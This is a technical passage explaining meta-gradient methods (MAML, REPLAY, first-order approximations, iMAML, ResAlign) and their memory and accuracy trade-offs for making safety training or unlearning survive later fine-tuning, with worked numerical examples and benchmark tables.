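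Most people fine-tune with Adam, an update rule that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. The same calculation works if the averages count as part of what each step changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write any such run as

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z),$$

where the state s_t holds the weights and the averages, and z is whatever the developer chose before training. If a_t is the gradient of the final result with respect to s_t, then a_t = a_{t+1} ∂h_t/∂s_t, which plays the part of multiplying by (I − ηH_k). When z is the starting weights, the answer is the part of a₀ that belongs to the weights.

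But z can also affect every step, as the learning rates do, which Huisman and colleagues count among the things that meta-learning can tune. Each step then contributes a term to the gradient, and the software adds these terms up. The same happens if the simulated fine-tuner trains only a LoRA adapter while the developer changes the underlying weights, because those weights affect every gradient that the adapter receives.

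### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

For a model with n weights, H has n² entries. With 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers, or 256 million terabytes in 32-bit precision. Fortunately, the calculation needs only the product of H with one vector v. To get this Hessian-vector product, software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the resulting number while holding v fixed:

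$$Hv = \nabla\big(\nabla L\cdot v\big).$$

For example, if L = a²b, its gradient is (2ab, a²). The dot product of this gradient with v = (1, 0) is 2ab. The gradient of 2ab is (2b, 2a), which is the first column of the Hessian H, obtained without computing the second column.

Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* that the time and memory for such a product stay within a constant factor of those for an ordinary gradient, however large the model is. The constant still matters in practice. Differentiating a gradient means making a backward pass over a backward pass, which Engstrom and colleagues say takes two to three times as many operations as a single backward pass. Their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic, and it can't use FlashAttention, the specialised code that makes ordinary training of language models fast, which doesn't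 support second derivatives.

Better software can save some of the extra time and memory. *GradMem* (2026), in which a language model stores a text in memory by taking gradient steps, came with a faster implementation of the second backward pass through attention. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, this reduced the time from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 GB.

### MAML

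MAML, the method of Finn and colleagues, uses this gradient directly. After the inner step for each task i in a batch, it computes the gradient of the task's loss at the new weights and multiplies that gradient by (I − ηH_i). It then sums the results and moves θ a small step against the total. The multiplication requires Hessian-vector products. Omitting it gives a first-order approximation, which made the network computation about 33% faster.

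Finn and colleagues illustrated the method with sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and a small network had to reproduce it from ten points after a single gradient step. When all the points it received lay in one half of the wave, the trained network could still fill in the other half, so it had learned what sine waves have in common. A network pre-trained on the same waves in the ordinary way could not adapt using so few points.

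The MAML network also kept improving when given more fine-tuning steps than the single step it was trained for. A developer can count on this only when the inner and outer losses have the same aim.

### What a long run does to the gradient

The earlier example of a model with one weight, now with smaller steps, makes this easy to calculate. Let the fine-tuning loss be (φ − 1)², the step size 0.1, and the outer loss φ²/2, so the fine-tuner again wants φ = 1 and the developer φ = 0. The slope of the fine-tuning loss is 2(φ − 1) and its curvature is 2, so each factor (1 − ηH) is 0.8. Each step also multiplies the distance to 1 by 0.8. A run of K steps from θ = 0 therefore ends at 1 − 0.8^K, and the meta-gradient is

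$$0.8^K\,(1-0.8^K).$$

| Inner steps | End point from θ = 0 | Meta-gradient at θ = 0 | Start needed to end at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.160 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.250 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.096 | −8.3 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.011 | −85.7 |

The meta-gradient is the product of how bad the result of fine-tuning is and how much the final weights still depend on the starting weights. As the number of steps increases, the meta-gradient first grows because the result gets worse, then shrinks because the starting weights matter less. After 20 steps, the result is nearly as bad as possible, and there is almost no gradient left for improving it. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the same problem in MAML, where the dependence of the fine-tuned weights on the starting weights "shrinks and vanishes" as the number of steps grows.

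Taking bigger outer steps to compensate would not help much, because the start that solves the problem, −85.7, is so far away. A model released there would have an outer loss of about 3,700 before anyone fine-tuned it. If the developer adds a retain loss of θ²/2 with weight λ = 0.25, the best start for a 3-step run is −0.49, and the run ends at 0.24 instead of 0.488. For a 20-step run, the best start is −0.05 and the run still ends at 0.988, so the optimum is almost the same as doing nothing. The outer loss can therefore level off in a long simulation even though training has not succeeded.

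The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because with only one weight the starting point cannot have a lasting effect. Suppose there are two weights and the fine-tuning loss is (φ₁ + φ₂ − 1)², while the developer still wants φ₁ = 0. Gradient steps change both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. From (0, 0), the run ends at (0.5, 0.5), and the meta-gradient settles at (0.25, −0.25) rather than going to zero. Any start where φ₂ exceeds φ₁ by 1, including (0, 1) itself, ends at (0, 1), which minimises the fine-tuning loss and gives the developer φ₁ = 0. Large networks have billions of weights, and a typical customer's data constrain only some directions among them, so a property that depends on the other directions can survive a long run.

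A hostile fine-tuner can choose a different loss, though. One that pulls on φ₁ alone brings back the one-weight case.

Real losses also curve downwards in places. With a curvature of −2, the factor becomes 1.2, and 20 steps multiply the gradient by 38 instead of shrinking it. Very strong upward curvature also makes the gradient grow, because the steps overshoot. At a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and 20 steps multiply the gradient by more than 3,000. A developer might create such curvature on purpose to make fine-tuning harder.

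A real loss can also have several valleys. The start may then determine which valley the run ends in, and this effect can persist however many more steps are taken. But the meta-gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the start. If the start is well inside one valley, the meta-gradient fades to zero as in the one-weight example, even if a better valley lies a moderate distance away.

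### What has to stay in memory

Backpropagating through the run requires the state at every step, because each H_k depends on φ_k. With Adam in 32-bit precision, a state has three four-byte numbers per weight. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 96 GB, so storing 64 steps takes about 6.1 TB. The 500-step run that Tamirisa and colleagues assume for an attacker would take 48 TB.

These figures leave out the activations, the intermediate results computed between input and loss and used again in the backward pass. A direct approach is to differentiate the whole run with standard software, which stores the activations of every step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this would take terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits. In the experiments of Rajeswaran and colleagues, a four-layer image network filled a 12 GB graphics card after about 16 inner steps.

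The usual remedy is to store only the states and recompute the activations for one step at a time. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, reduced the remaining activation memory further without approximating anything. Standard software differentiates a gradient by using reverse mode twice, working back from the result through stored activations each time. Forward mode carries a derivative along with the computation, so it doesn't need to store activations for later. It handles only one direction at a time, which is enough for a Hessian-vector product. Because the Hessian is symmetric, using forward mode for the outer differentiation gives the same product.

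They tested this on MAML with language models of 44 million to 16 billion weights. For the larger models, peak activation memory fell about tenfold on GPUs and 23- to 25-fold on Google's TPUs. Above a billion weights, the standard version would have needed more than ten times the memory of any available device. The time savings were smaller, with a median of 12% and a maximum of 25% across a range of smaller models and three kinds of meta-learning. The method does not reduce the 96 GB per step needed for the states.

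A developer can store much less state by assuming that the fine-tuner changes fewer weights. If the inner loop trains an adapter with 40 million weights, each state takes about half a gigabyte and 64 states take 31 GB. But the simulation then covers only fine-tuners who use that kind of adapter, and Guo and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning can affect refusals very differently.

### Replaying the run

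The developer can also save fewer states and recreate the missing ones. If training is deterministic, with the same data order and the same random numbers each time, rerunning it from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly. Saving every other state halves the storage but requires rerunning half the steps.

Engstrom and colleagues take this idea further with an algorithm called REPLAY. For a run of T steps, it stores on the order of k log_k T states at a time and performs 1 + log_k T training runs, where the developer chooses k. With 64 steps and k = 4, it first goes through the run and saves states 0, 16, 32 and 48. It then reruns the last quarter from state 48, saving states 48, 52, 56 and 60. Next, it reruns from state 60 and saves states 60 to 63.

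With those in memory, it differentiates back through the last four steps, deletes their states, rebuilds the four before them, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. There are three levels with at most four states each, so it holds about 12 states at once. Each level adds about one extra pass through the run, which makes four runs in total.

| Method for 64 steps | States held | Training runs | Storage for 8 billion weights |
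|---|---|---|---|
| Store every state | 64 | 1 | 6.1 TB |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 12 | 7 | 1.2 TB |
| REPLAY, k = 4 | 12 | 4 | 1.2 TB |
| REPLAY, k = 8 | 16 | 3 | 1.5 TB |

The saving grows with the length of the run. For about 500 steps, k = 8 needs about 24 states and four runs. The states take up 2.3 TB instead of 48 TB.

Other exact methods avoid storing past states, but they don't suit this problem. Forward-mode differentiation needs no history, but the computation grows with the number of quantities the developer wants to tune, here billions of starting weights. Reversible training recovers each state from the one after it by running the update backwards. Engstrom and colleagues reject it because ordinary gradient descent isn't reversible in this sense and because rounding errors cause problems.

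REPLAY makes it feasible to compute a single meta-gradient, but a developer needs one for every outer update. With 1,000 updates, one simulated run of 64 steps per update, and k = 4, training takes 256,000 ordinary steps and differentiates back through another 64,000. Training the safeguard in the usual way would take 1,000 steps for the same number of updates. Simulating several fine-tuners per update, as the average over 𝒜 requires, multiplies the step counts further.

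Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models of up to 2 billion weights. *GUILD* (2026), a system for collecting demonstrations that robots learn from, uses the same kind of exact gradient to estimate how each demonstration affects the finished controller. Storing hundreds of intermediate models would also have taken too much memory there.

### When the exact gradient is no use

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. One possible cause is that the product of factors grows too large. If every factor were 1.2, 500 steps would multiply the gradient by about 4 × 10³⁹, which is more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. Curvature varies during a real run, but moderate average growth per step is enough to cause this overflow.

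A finite gradient can also mislead, because it describes the effect of an infinitely small change, while the developer has to make a change of some definite size. If the result of fine-tuning varies erratically with the starting weights, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away.

Optimisation theory has a standard measure for this. A function f is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A gradient step of size 1/β then lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/2β. Checking this for a training run would mean comparing all possible starting choices, so Engstrom and colleagues replaced it with a test that takes three runs. They train with the choice z, then with z + hv and z + 2hv, where v is a direction and h a small number, and compute

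$$S = \left|\frac{f(z+2hv)-2f(z+hv)+f(z)}{h^2}\right|.$$

Here f is the final result, such as the loss after training. S measures how much the slope changes between the first move and the second, so a small value means f changes smoothly. Errors in computing the meta-gradient can't affect the test, because the test doesn't use it.

Since a value such as S = 200 is hard to interpret, they also defined a version that looks at the trained weights:

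$$\hat S = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_i d_i}\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta'_j).$$

Δ_j is the change in the final value of weight j after the first move, Δ′_j is the change after the second, and d_j is the size of the total change. This version runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A score of 1 means that every weight that changed kept changing in the same direction, and 0 means that the changes after the first move gave no indication of the changes after the second. They call a training procedure with a high score metasmooth.

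They then looked for changes to training that raised the score. They tested these on a small image classifier, where the choice z was a set of changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images. The standard procedures were not metasmooth. Batch size and network width played a part, but the crucial changes were placing batch normalisation (a layer that rescales intermediate values) before the nonlinear functions instead of after them, and scaling down the network's final output. The smoothest versions lost little accuracy, and the score strongly predicted how well the meta-gradient worked for optimisation.

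Smooth training made the exact gradient practical. Engstrom and colleagues used it to choose training data for a model that matches images with text, and beat the best previous method by about as much as that method had beaten random selection. They also selected data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small language model, which then scored 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 35.2% when trained on all the data. Its score on a broad knowledge exam rose from 41.2% to 42.5%. This experiment showed signs of overfitting, because the researchers were tuning 270,679 data weights to lower the loss on a handful of target examples. A developer who adjusts billions of weights using an outer loss that measures a safeguard on a few dozen prompts should expect the same problem.

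In a further experiment, changing 2.5% of an image classifier's training data reduced its accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier method had reduced it by less than one point. The changes were computed for a smooth training procedure, but most of the effect carried over to a standard one, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. A developer who simulates fine-tuning is in a similar position, because they can smooth the simulation but not the run that somebody else performs later.

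The evidence is indirect, because these experiments tuned data and learning rates rather than starting weights, and language models generally have no batch normalisation to move. A developer can at least run the three-run test on their own simulated fine-tuning, with the starting weights as z, before computing any meta-gradients. If the score is near zero, shorter runs, smaller inner steps and larger batches are reasonable first things to try.

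### Language models trained through their own updates

The largest demonstration of this kind of gradient in a language model is *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), which is about processing long texts rather than safeguards. Looking back at every earlier token takes more compute as the text grows, so the paper's model, TTT-E2E, looks back over only a limited window. To retain information from before that window, it keeps training as it reads. After every 1,000 or so tokens, it takes a gradient step on its errors in predicting them, then reads the next stretch with the updated weights.

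Those gradient steps are the inner loop. The outer loss is the average prediction error over the whole text, with each stretch scored using the weights from just before the model trained on it:

$$L_{\text{out}}(W_0) = \frac1T\sum_{i}\;\sum_{t\in\text{stretch }i}\ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

W₀ denotes the starting weights, W_i the weights after i steps, and ℓ_t the error on token t. The developer improves W₀ by differentiating the loss through the updates. The loss includes errors from every stage of the run, and the early ones depend on W₀ through few updates or none, so the gradient can't fade in the way it does when the loss covers only the end. The first stretch of tokens, which the model reads before any update, also works like a retain loss. A developer of safeguards could copy this approach by scoring the simulated run at several points instead of only at the end.

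In a small test, Tandon and colleagues compared training through the updates with the older practice of training a model normally and then updating it while it reads. The older practice did only slightly better than no updates at all. Training through the updates made the same simple network, which had no attention layers, perform almost as well as one with attention over the full text. The benefit therefore came mainly from preparing the weights for the updates.

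They trained models of up to 3 billion weights on up to 164 billion tokens. At the largest size, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention at every length they tested, up to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it also processed its input 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at recalling details, evidently because updating the weights preserved the gist of a text but lost most of the specifics. In three tests that hid a short string in 128,000 tokens of text, it found the string 6%, 5% and 3% of the time, compared with 99%, 86% and 64% for full attention.

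Tandon and colleagues had to restrict the inner loop to keep the process stable. A step on a single token could make the gradient explode by chance, which is one reason they used longer stretches. Updating the attention or normalisation layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable, so they updated only one type of layer, and only in the last quarter of the network. They could impose these limits because they designed both loops. But a developer preparing for other people's fine-tuning has to simulate what those people will do, and many of them will update every layer.

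Training on texts of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention, although at 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times as fast. Most pre-training uses short texts, so Tandon and colleagues call the slowdown at short lengths a significant limitation. Part of it comes from recomputing saved states, and part from attention code that doesn't support second derivatives. They suggest starting from a model pre-trained in the ordinary way and using the slower method only for the last part of training. A developer who wants to protect an existing model would start from a pre-trained model anyway.

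*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to reasoning. The method trains a model's LoRA adapter on eight attempts by other models at a maths problem, then asks the model for its own solution. The outer loop optimises the adapter's starting weights so that this brief training will help.

In one test, all eight attempts were wrong, but a 4-billion-parameter model still solved 39.1% of problems from AIME 2026, a school mathematics contest. When it trained on the attempts from an unprepared adapter, it solved 14.2%. A version that had learned directly from expert solutions, without an inner loop, solved the same share. The gaps were at least as wide on three other sets of problems.

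Even with small models and adapters, Wu and colleagues truncated the gradient calculation to save memory, as *PERK* (2025), an earlier method for reasoning over long texts, had done. *PERK* runs all the inner steps but stores only the information needed to differentiate through the last few, which makes the meta-gradient slightly less accurate.

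## Cheaper approximations to the gradient

Most of the extra memory and computation for the exact meta-gradient comes from the factors (I − ηH_k), one for each step of the inner loop. A developer can leave them out, or replace them with a single factor that depends only on the inner loop's final parameters.

### Leaving out the curvature

The first-order approximation leaves the factors out. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, describe fine-tuning as adding a series of step vectors to the starting weights, and the approximation treats those vectors as constants. Shifting the start by δ would then shift the end by δ as well. The Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the end point responds to the start, becomes the identity matrix, and

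$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\phi_K) \approx \nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi_K).$$

The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy, computes the ordinary gradient of the outer loss at the copy's weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. When the aim is fast adaptation, this method is called first-order MAML.

With this approximation, the inner loop for the model with 8 billion weights stores only its current 96 GB state and a 32 GB copy of the starting weights, however long it runs. Storing all the states of a 64-step run would take 6.1 TB. The only computation beyond the run itself is one ordinary gradient, and FlashAttention works as usual because there are no second derivatives. Tamirisa and colleagues also use a first-order gradient to train their safeguards.

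In the one-weight example, the outer loss φ²/2 has slope φ, so the first-order gradient equals the end point. After 3 steps it is 0.488, while the exact gradient is 0.250. After 20 steps the two values are 0.988 and 0.011. The approximation has the right sign both times, but after 20 steps it is about 87 times too large because it ignores how much fine-tuning shrinks any change to the starting weight.

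The gradient's size matters once it is weighed against a retain loss. With a retain loss of θ²/2, weighted by 0.25, the best start for a 20-step run is −0.05, but following the first-order gradient leads to −3.78. This raises the retain loss to 7.1 and only moves the end point from 0.988 to 0.945. The full objective is then more than four times as high as it would be if the model were left at 0. For a 3-step run, the first-order gradient leads to −0.64, fairly close to the optimum of −0.49.

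With more than one weight, the first-order gradient can also have the wrong direction. In the two-weight example, the exact gradient after a long run is (0.25, −0.25), so the developer should lower the first weight and raise the second. The first-order gradient is (0.5, 0). Following it from (0, 0) leads to a start at (−1, 0), whereas following the exact gradient leads to (−0.5, 0.5). Fine-tuning takes both starts to (0, 1), where the developer's loss is zero. But the first-order start is further from the original model, and its outer loss at release is 0.5, compared with 0.125 for the exact-gradient start.

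### When the direction stays useful

A small step against the first-order gradient v still lowers the outer loss if v is less than 90 degrees from the exact gradient. For a single inner step, this requires

$$v^\top(I-\eta H)v > 0,$$

so the step size times the curvature along v has to be below 1. If the fine-tuner's steps overshoot, the sign can flip. With a curvature of 25 and a step size of 0.1, each factor is −1.5, and after an odd number of steps the first-order gradient points in exactly the wrong direction. A developer who tries to obstruct fine-tuning by creating strong curvature may therefore make their own first-order gradient unreliable.

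The approximation doesn't lose all information about curvature, because it measures the outer gradient after the weights have moved. Write g_in and g_out for the gradients of the two losses at the start, and H_in and H_out for their Hessians. For one small step,

$$\text{exact} \approx g_{\text{out}} - \eta H_{\text{out}}g_{\text{in}} - \eta H_{\text{in}}g_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{first-order} \approx g_{\text{out}} - \eta H_{\text{out}}g_{\text{in}}.$$

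Together, the two Hessian terms push the initial weights towards values where the two gradients align. First-order MAML keeps only one of these terms. Nichol and colleagues study the case where both losses come from random batches of the same task. The two terms are then equal on average, so dropping one halves the effect without changing its direction. Their analysis holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small.

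For a safeguard, the customer's loss and the developer's differ by design, so the two Hessian terms can point in different directions, and dropping one may matter more than it does in meta-learning. Good results from meta-learning are therefore only partial evidence that the approximation will work for safeguards.

First-order MAML's results were mostly good. On Mini-ImageNet, where a network has to sort pictures into five classes after seeing one example of each, full MAML scored 48.7% and first-order MAML 48.1%, well within the margin of error. The gap was wider on a test with 20 classes of handwritten characters from Omniglot, again with one example of each, where full MAML scored 95.8% and first-order MAML 89.4%. Nichol and colleagues also found that first-order MAML got significantly worse when the batch for the outer gradient overlapped with the data from the inner loop, so a developer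 should use separate data for each.

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, prove that first-order MAML can't in general bring the exact gradient below the order of ησ, where σ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ. Full MAML can make it arbitrarily small. First-order training settles where the tasks' first-order gradients v_i average to zero. The exact gradient at that point is −η times the average of H_i v_i, which generally isn't zero when the tasks' gradients differ. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) splits the error into a sampling part, which shrinks as the data grow, and an approximation part, which does not.

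There is a middle way that needs no second derivatives. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, so two ordinary gradients at nearby points give an estimate:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\phi+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(\phi-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Fallah and colleagues call their version Hessian-free MAML and prove that it recovers the accuracy of full MAML.

However, using a noisy estimate of curvature can be worse than using none. *ES-MAML* (2019) estimates derivatives by randomly perturbing the weights. Leaving out the Hessian estimate made learning faster on one simulated robot task, while keeping it was slightly better on another, though the error bars there were large.

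### Reptile

Nichol and colleagues also introduced Reptile, which has no separate outer gradient at all. It fine-tunes on one task for several steps and then moves the start part of the way towards the result:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\phi_K - \theta).$$

With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as ordinary training on all the tasks together. In the sine-wave problem, ordinary training only teaches the network to output zero, because the average of all the waves is zero everywhere. With more inner steps, Reptile finds weights from which the network can quickly learn any particular wave, again because the later gradients in each run carry information about curvature.

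Reptile scored 50.0% on the Mini-ImageNet test and 89.4% on the 20-class Omniglot test. Huisman and colleagues consider its theoretical basis a little weaker than MAML's, because Reptile doesn't directly optimise for fast learning. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) states that the bias of Reptile's gradient is not clear in general.

This method is of little use to a developer of safeguards, because the update contains only the fine-tuner's loss. Moving the starting weights towards a customer's fine-tuned weights makes that customer's task easier to learn, but does not specifically protect refusals. Moving them towards a hostile fine-tuner's weights would complete part of the hostile fine-tuning in advance.

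### Differentiating the end point instead of the path

Implicit differentiation keeps the curvature but needs it at only one point. Rajeswaran and colleagues used it in iMAML, short for implicit MAML. They add a penalty to the inner loss for moving away from the start:

$$G(\phi) = L_{\text{in}}(\phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here λ is the strength of this penalty and has nothing to do with the weight of the retain loss. Suppose that fine-tuning finds the minimum φ* of G. The slope there is zero, so

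$$\nabla L_{\text{in}}(\phi^*) + \lambda(\phi^*-\theta) = 0.$$

Now shift the start by a small amount δ. The minimum shifts by some amount Δ, and the slope at the new minimum must be zero too. The first term changes by HΔ and the second by λ(Δ − δ), which gives

$$H\Delta + \lambda(\Delta-\delta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}H\Big)^{-1}\delta.$$

The matrix in front of δ is the Jacobian. Because it is symmetric, the meta-gradient is

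$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\phi^*) = \Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}H\Big)^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi^*).$$

In the one-weight example with λ = 2, the fine-tuner starts at 0, minimises (φ − 1)² + φ², and ends at 0.5. The curvature of the original loss is 2, so the Jacobian is 1/(1 + 2/2) = 0.5 and the meta-gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

In a direction with curvature h, the Jacobian equals λ/(λ + h), so a change to the starting point carries over almost fully to the fine-tuned result where the loss is flat, but only slightly where it curves strongly. The formula doesn't depend on the path of the inner loop, so the developer can discard the earlier states, and memory use doesn't grow with the number of inner steps. The inner loop can even use a non-differentiable optimiser.

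### Applying the inverse without forming it

Like the Hessian, the matrix A = I + H/λ is too large to store, let alone invert. But the developer needs only the vector w that solves Aw = v, where v is the gradient of the outer loss at φ*. This w also minimises ½wᵀAw − wᵀv. (The version in Rajeswaran and colleagues' paper lacks the ½, and anyone who implements it as printed will get half the right answer.)

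The conjugate gradient method finds w with nothing more than Hessian-vector products. It starts with w = 0, a remaining error r = v and a search direction p = v. Each iteration computes Ap and then updates

$$a=\frac{r^\top r}{p^\top A p},\quad w\leftarrow w+ap,\quad r'=r-aAp,\quad p\leftarrow r'+\frac{r'^\top r'}{r^\top r}\,p,\quad r\leftarrow r'.$$

The step length a is the best possible one along p. The rule for the next direction ensures that later steps don't undo the progress of earlier ones. In the one-weight example, v is 0.5 and A is 2, so the first iteration gives a = 0.5 and w = 0.25, which is the answer. A large model needs more iterations, but the method stores only four vectors, w, r, p and Ap. For 8 billion weights, these take 128 GB, regardless of how many steps the inner loop took.

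A simpler method writes the inverse as a series:

$$\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}H\Big)^{-1}v = v - \frac{1}{\lambda}Hv + \frac{1}{\lambda^2}H^2v - \cdots$$

The first term alone is the first-order approximation. According to *On Training Implicit Models* (2021), keeping the first L terms amounts to differentiating through only the last L steps of a run that has converged. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter, 2023) analyses differentiating only the last step. Its bound on the error grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which each step shrinks the distance to the solution. The shortcut therefore suits very fast optimisers, such as Newton's method near a minimum, but not gradient descent when it converges slowly.

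The series converges only if every curvature is smaller than λ in size. In the one-weight example, the curvature and λ are both 2, so the partial sums alternate between 0.5 and 0 and never approach 0.25. The conjugate gradient method does not have this restriction.

### Conditions for using the formula

The inner loop has to come close to the minimum of the penalised loss, and λI + H has to be positive definite there, meaning that the penalised loss curves upwards in every direction. If the second condition fails, the formula still gives a number. For example, the fine-tuning loss −(3/2)(φ − 1)² has curvature −3. With λ = 2 and a start of 0, the slope of the penalised loss is zero only at φ = 3, where the formula gives a Jacobian of 1/(1 − 3/2) = −2.

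But φ = 3 is a maximum of the penalised loss, so gradient descent from 0 moves away from it and never converges. Raising the start slightly also raises every later point on that path, so −2 has the wrong sign. A developer who uses conjugate gradients can catch this kind of failure by checking pᵀAp, since a negative value shows that the matrix A is not positive definite, although positive values in a few directions don't prove that it is.

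Raising λ above 3 would fix the problem but also weaken the simulated fine-tuner. In the original example, λ = 20 holds the end point at 0.09, so the developer would be preparing for a fine-tuner who barely trains the model.

The formula fits ordinary fine-tuning badly even where the curvature is harmless, because most people add no penalty and stop after a fixed number of steps. Stopping early keeps the weights near the start, so a developer can try to choose λ to imitate it. This works perfectly with one weight. For the 20-step run, a λ of about 0.023 gives both the right end point and the right gradient. But when there are many weights, one value of λ can't match all the curvatures. In a direction with curvature 0.1, those 20 steps preserve 82% of a change to the starting weights, while the formula with the same λ preserves only 19%. A property has the best chance of surviving in gently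 curved directions, so this error would lead the developer to undervalue the most useful changes.

If the fine-tuner uses no penalty and trains until the loss stops falling, the run ends where ∇L_in(φ) = 0, a condition that doesn't involve the starting point θ. When the loss has many minima, which one the run reaches depends on the path, which the formula doesn't include. A developer can at least measure the mismatch by computing ∇L_in(φ_K) + λ(φ_K − θ) at the end of a simulated run. If this vector isn't small compared with λ(φ_K − θ), the run hasn't reached the point that the formula assumes.

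### What iMAML achieved

Rajeswaran and colleagues bounded the error of their gradient. If the inner loop ends within δ of the true minimum, and the solution of the linear system is within δ′ of the correct one, the error is at most

$$\Big(\frac{2\lambda\rho B}{\mu^2}+\frac{\lambda L}{\mu}\Big)\delta+\delta'.$$

B bounds the gradient of the outer loss, L bounds how fast that gradient changes, and ρ bounds how fast the Hessian of the inner loss changes. The smallest curvature of the penalised loss is μ, and δ must be below μ/2ρ. In the one-weight example, ρ = 0, L = 1, μ = 4 and λ = 2, so stopping at 0.45 instead of 0.5 produces an error of at most 0.025. The gradient computed there is 0.225, which is off by exactly 0.025. When μ is close to zero, the bound becomes very large and a nearly finished inner loop is no longer accurate enough.

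They also proved that iMAML needs at most twice the memory of a single gradient calculation. In a regression problem with 50 weights, two conjugate gradient iterations left a small error and five removed it. With a limited number of inner steps, iMAML also came closer than MAML to the true derivative of the solution. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) later helped to explain such results by showing that, for quadratic losses, the derivative of an unfinished run can move away from the derivative of the solution before approaching it. But this advantage may not help a developer who expects people to stop fine-tuning early, because that developer wants the derivative of the unfinished run.

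On the 20-class Omniglot test, iMAML scored 94.5% with gradient descent in the inner loop and 96.2% with a more powerful optimiser, compared with 95.8% for MAML and 89.4% for the first-order version. On Mini-ImageNet it scored 49.0% and 49.3%, indistinguishable from MAML's 48.7% given margins of error of about 1.8 points. These were small image networks in 2019, and the researchers applied the penalty during testing as well as training, whereas a developer who releases a model can't make other people apply it.

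### ResAlign: making unlearning last in image generators

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, applied implicit differentiation to unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stay unable to produce sexual images after users had fine-tuned it on harmless pictures. Their method, ResAlign, minimises

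$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{out}}(\theta)+\beta\,L_{\text{out}}(\phi_K)+a\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

L_out is low when the model is bad at removing noise from sexual images, and the retain loss keeps its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. β sets the relative weight of behaviour at release and behaviour after fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues set β to 1, which removes the first term, the method worked much worse than at 0.9.

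To get the gradient of the middle term, they use the Moreau envelope of the fine-tuning loss:

$$M_\gamma(\theta)=\min_\phi\Big[L_{\text{in}}(\phi)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2\Big].$$

The envelope is the lowest value that the penalised loss can reach from a given start. This is the iMAML penalty with γ = 1/λ, so the Jacobian is the same. Unlike iMAML, ResAlign never adds the penalty to the simulated fine-tuning. It runs ordinary fine-tuning and then treats the result as if it minimised the penalised loss. From x₀ = 0, it computes

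$$x_{k+1}=\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi_K)-\gamma H x_k$$

five times with γ = 1, and takes x₅ as the meta-gradient. This is the series from before, cut off after five terms.

Each outer update simulates several fine-tuning runs, usually three. For each run, ResAlign randomly chooses the data, the step size, the number of steps (between 5 and 30), the optimiser, the form of the loss, and whether to train all the weights or a LoRA adapter. The data include everyday and explicit prompts.

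To test the result, Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for 200 steps on one of two harmless collections, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. They then generated images from 931 prompts that tend to produce sexual content and counted how many images a nudity detector flagged. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Flagged before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
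|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0% | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

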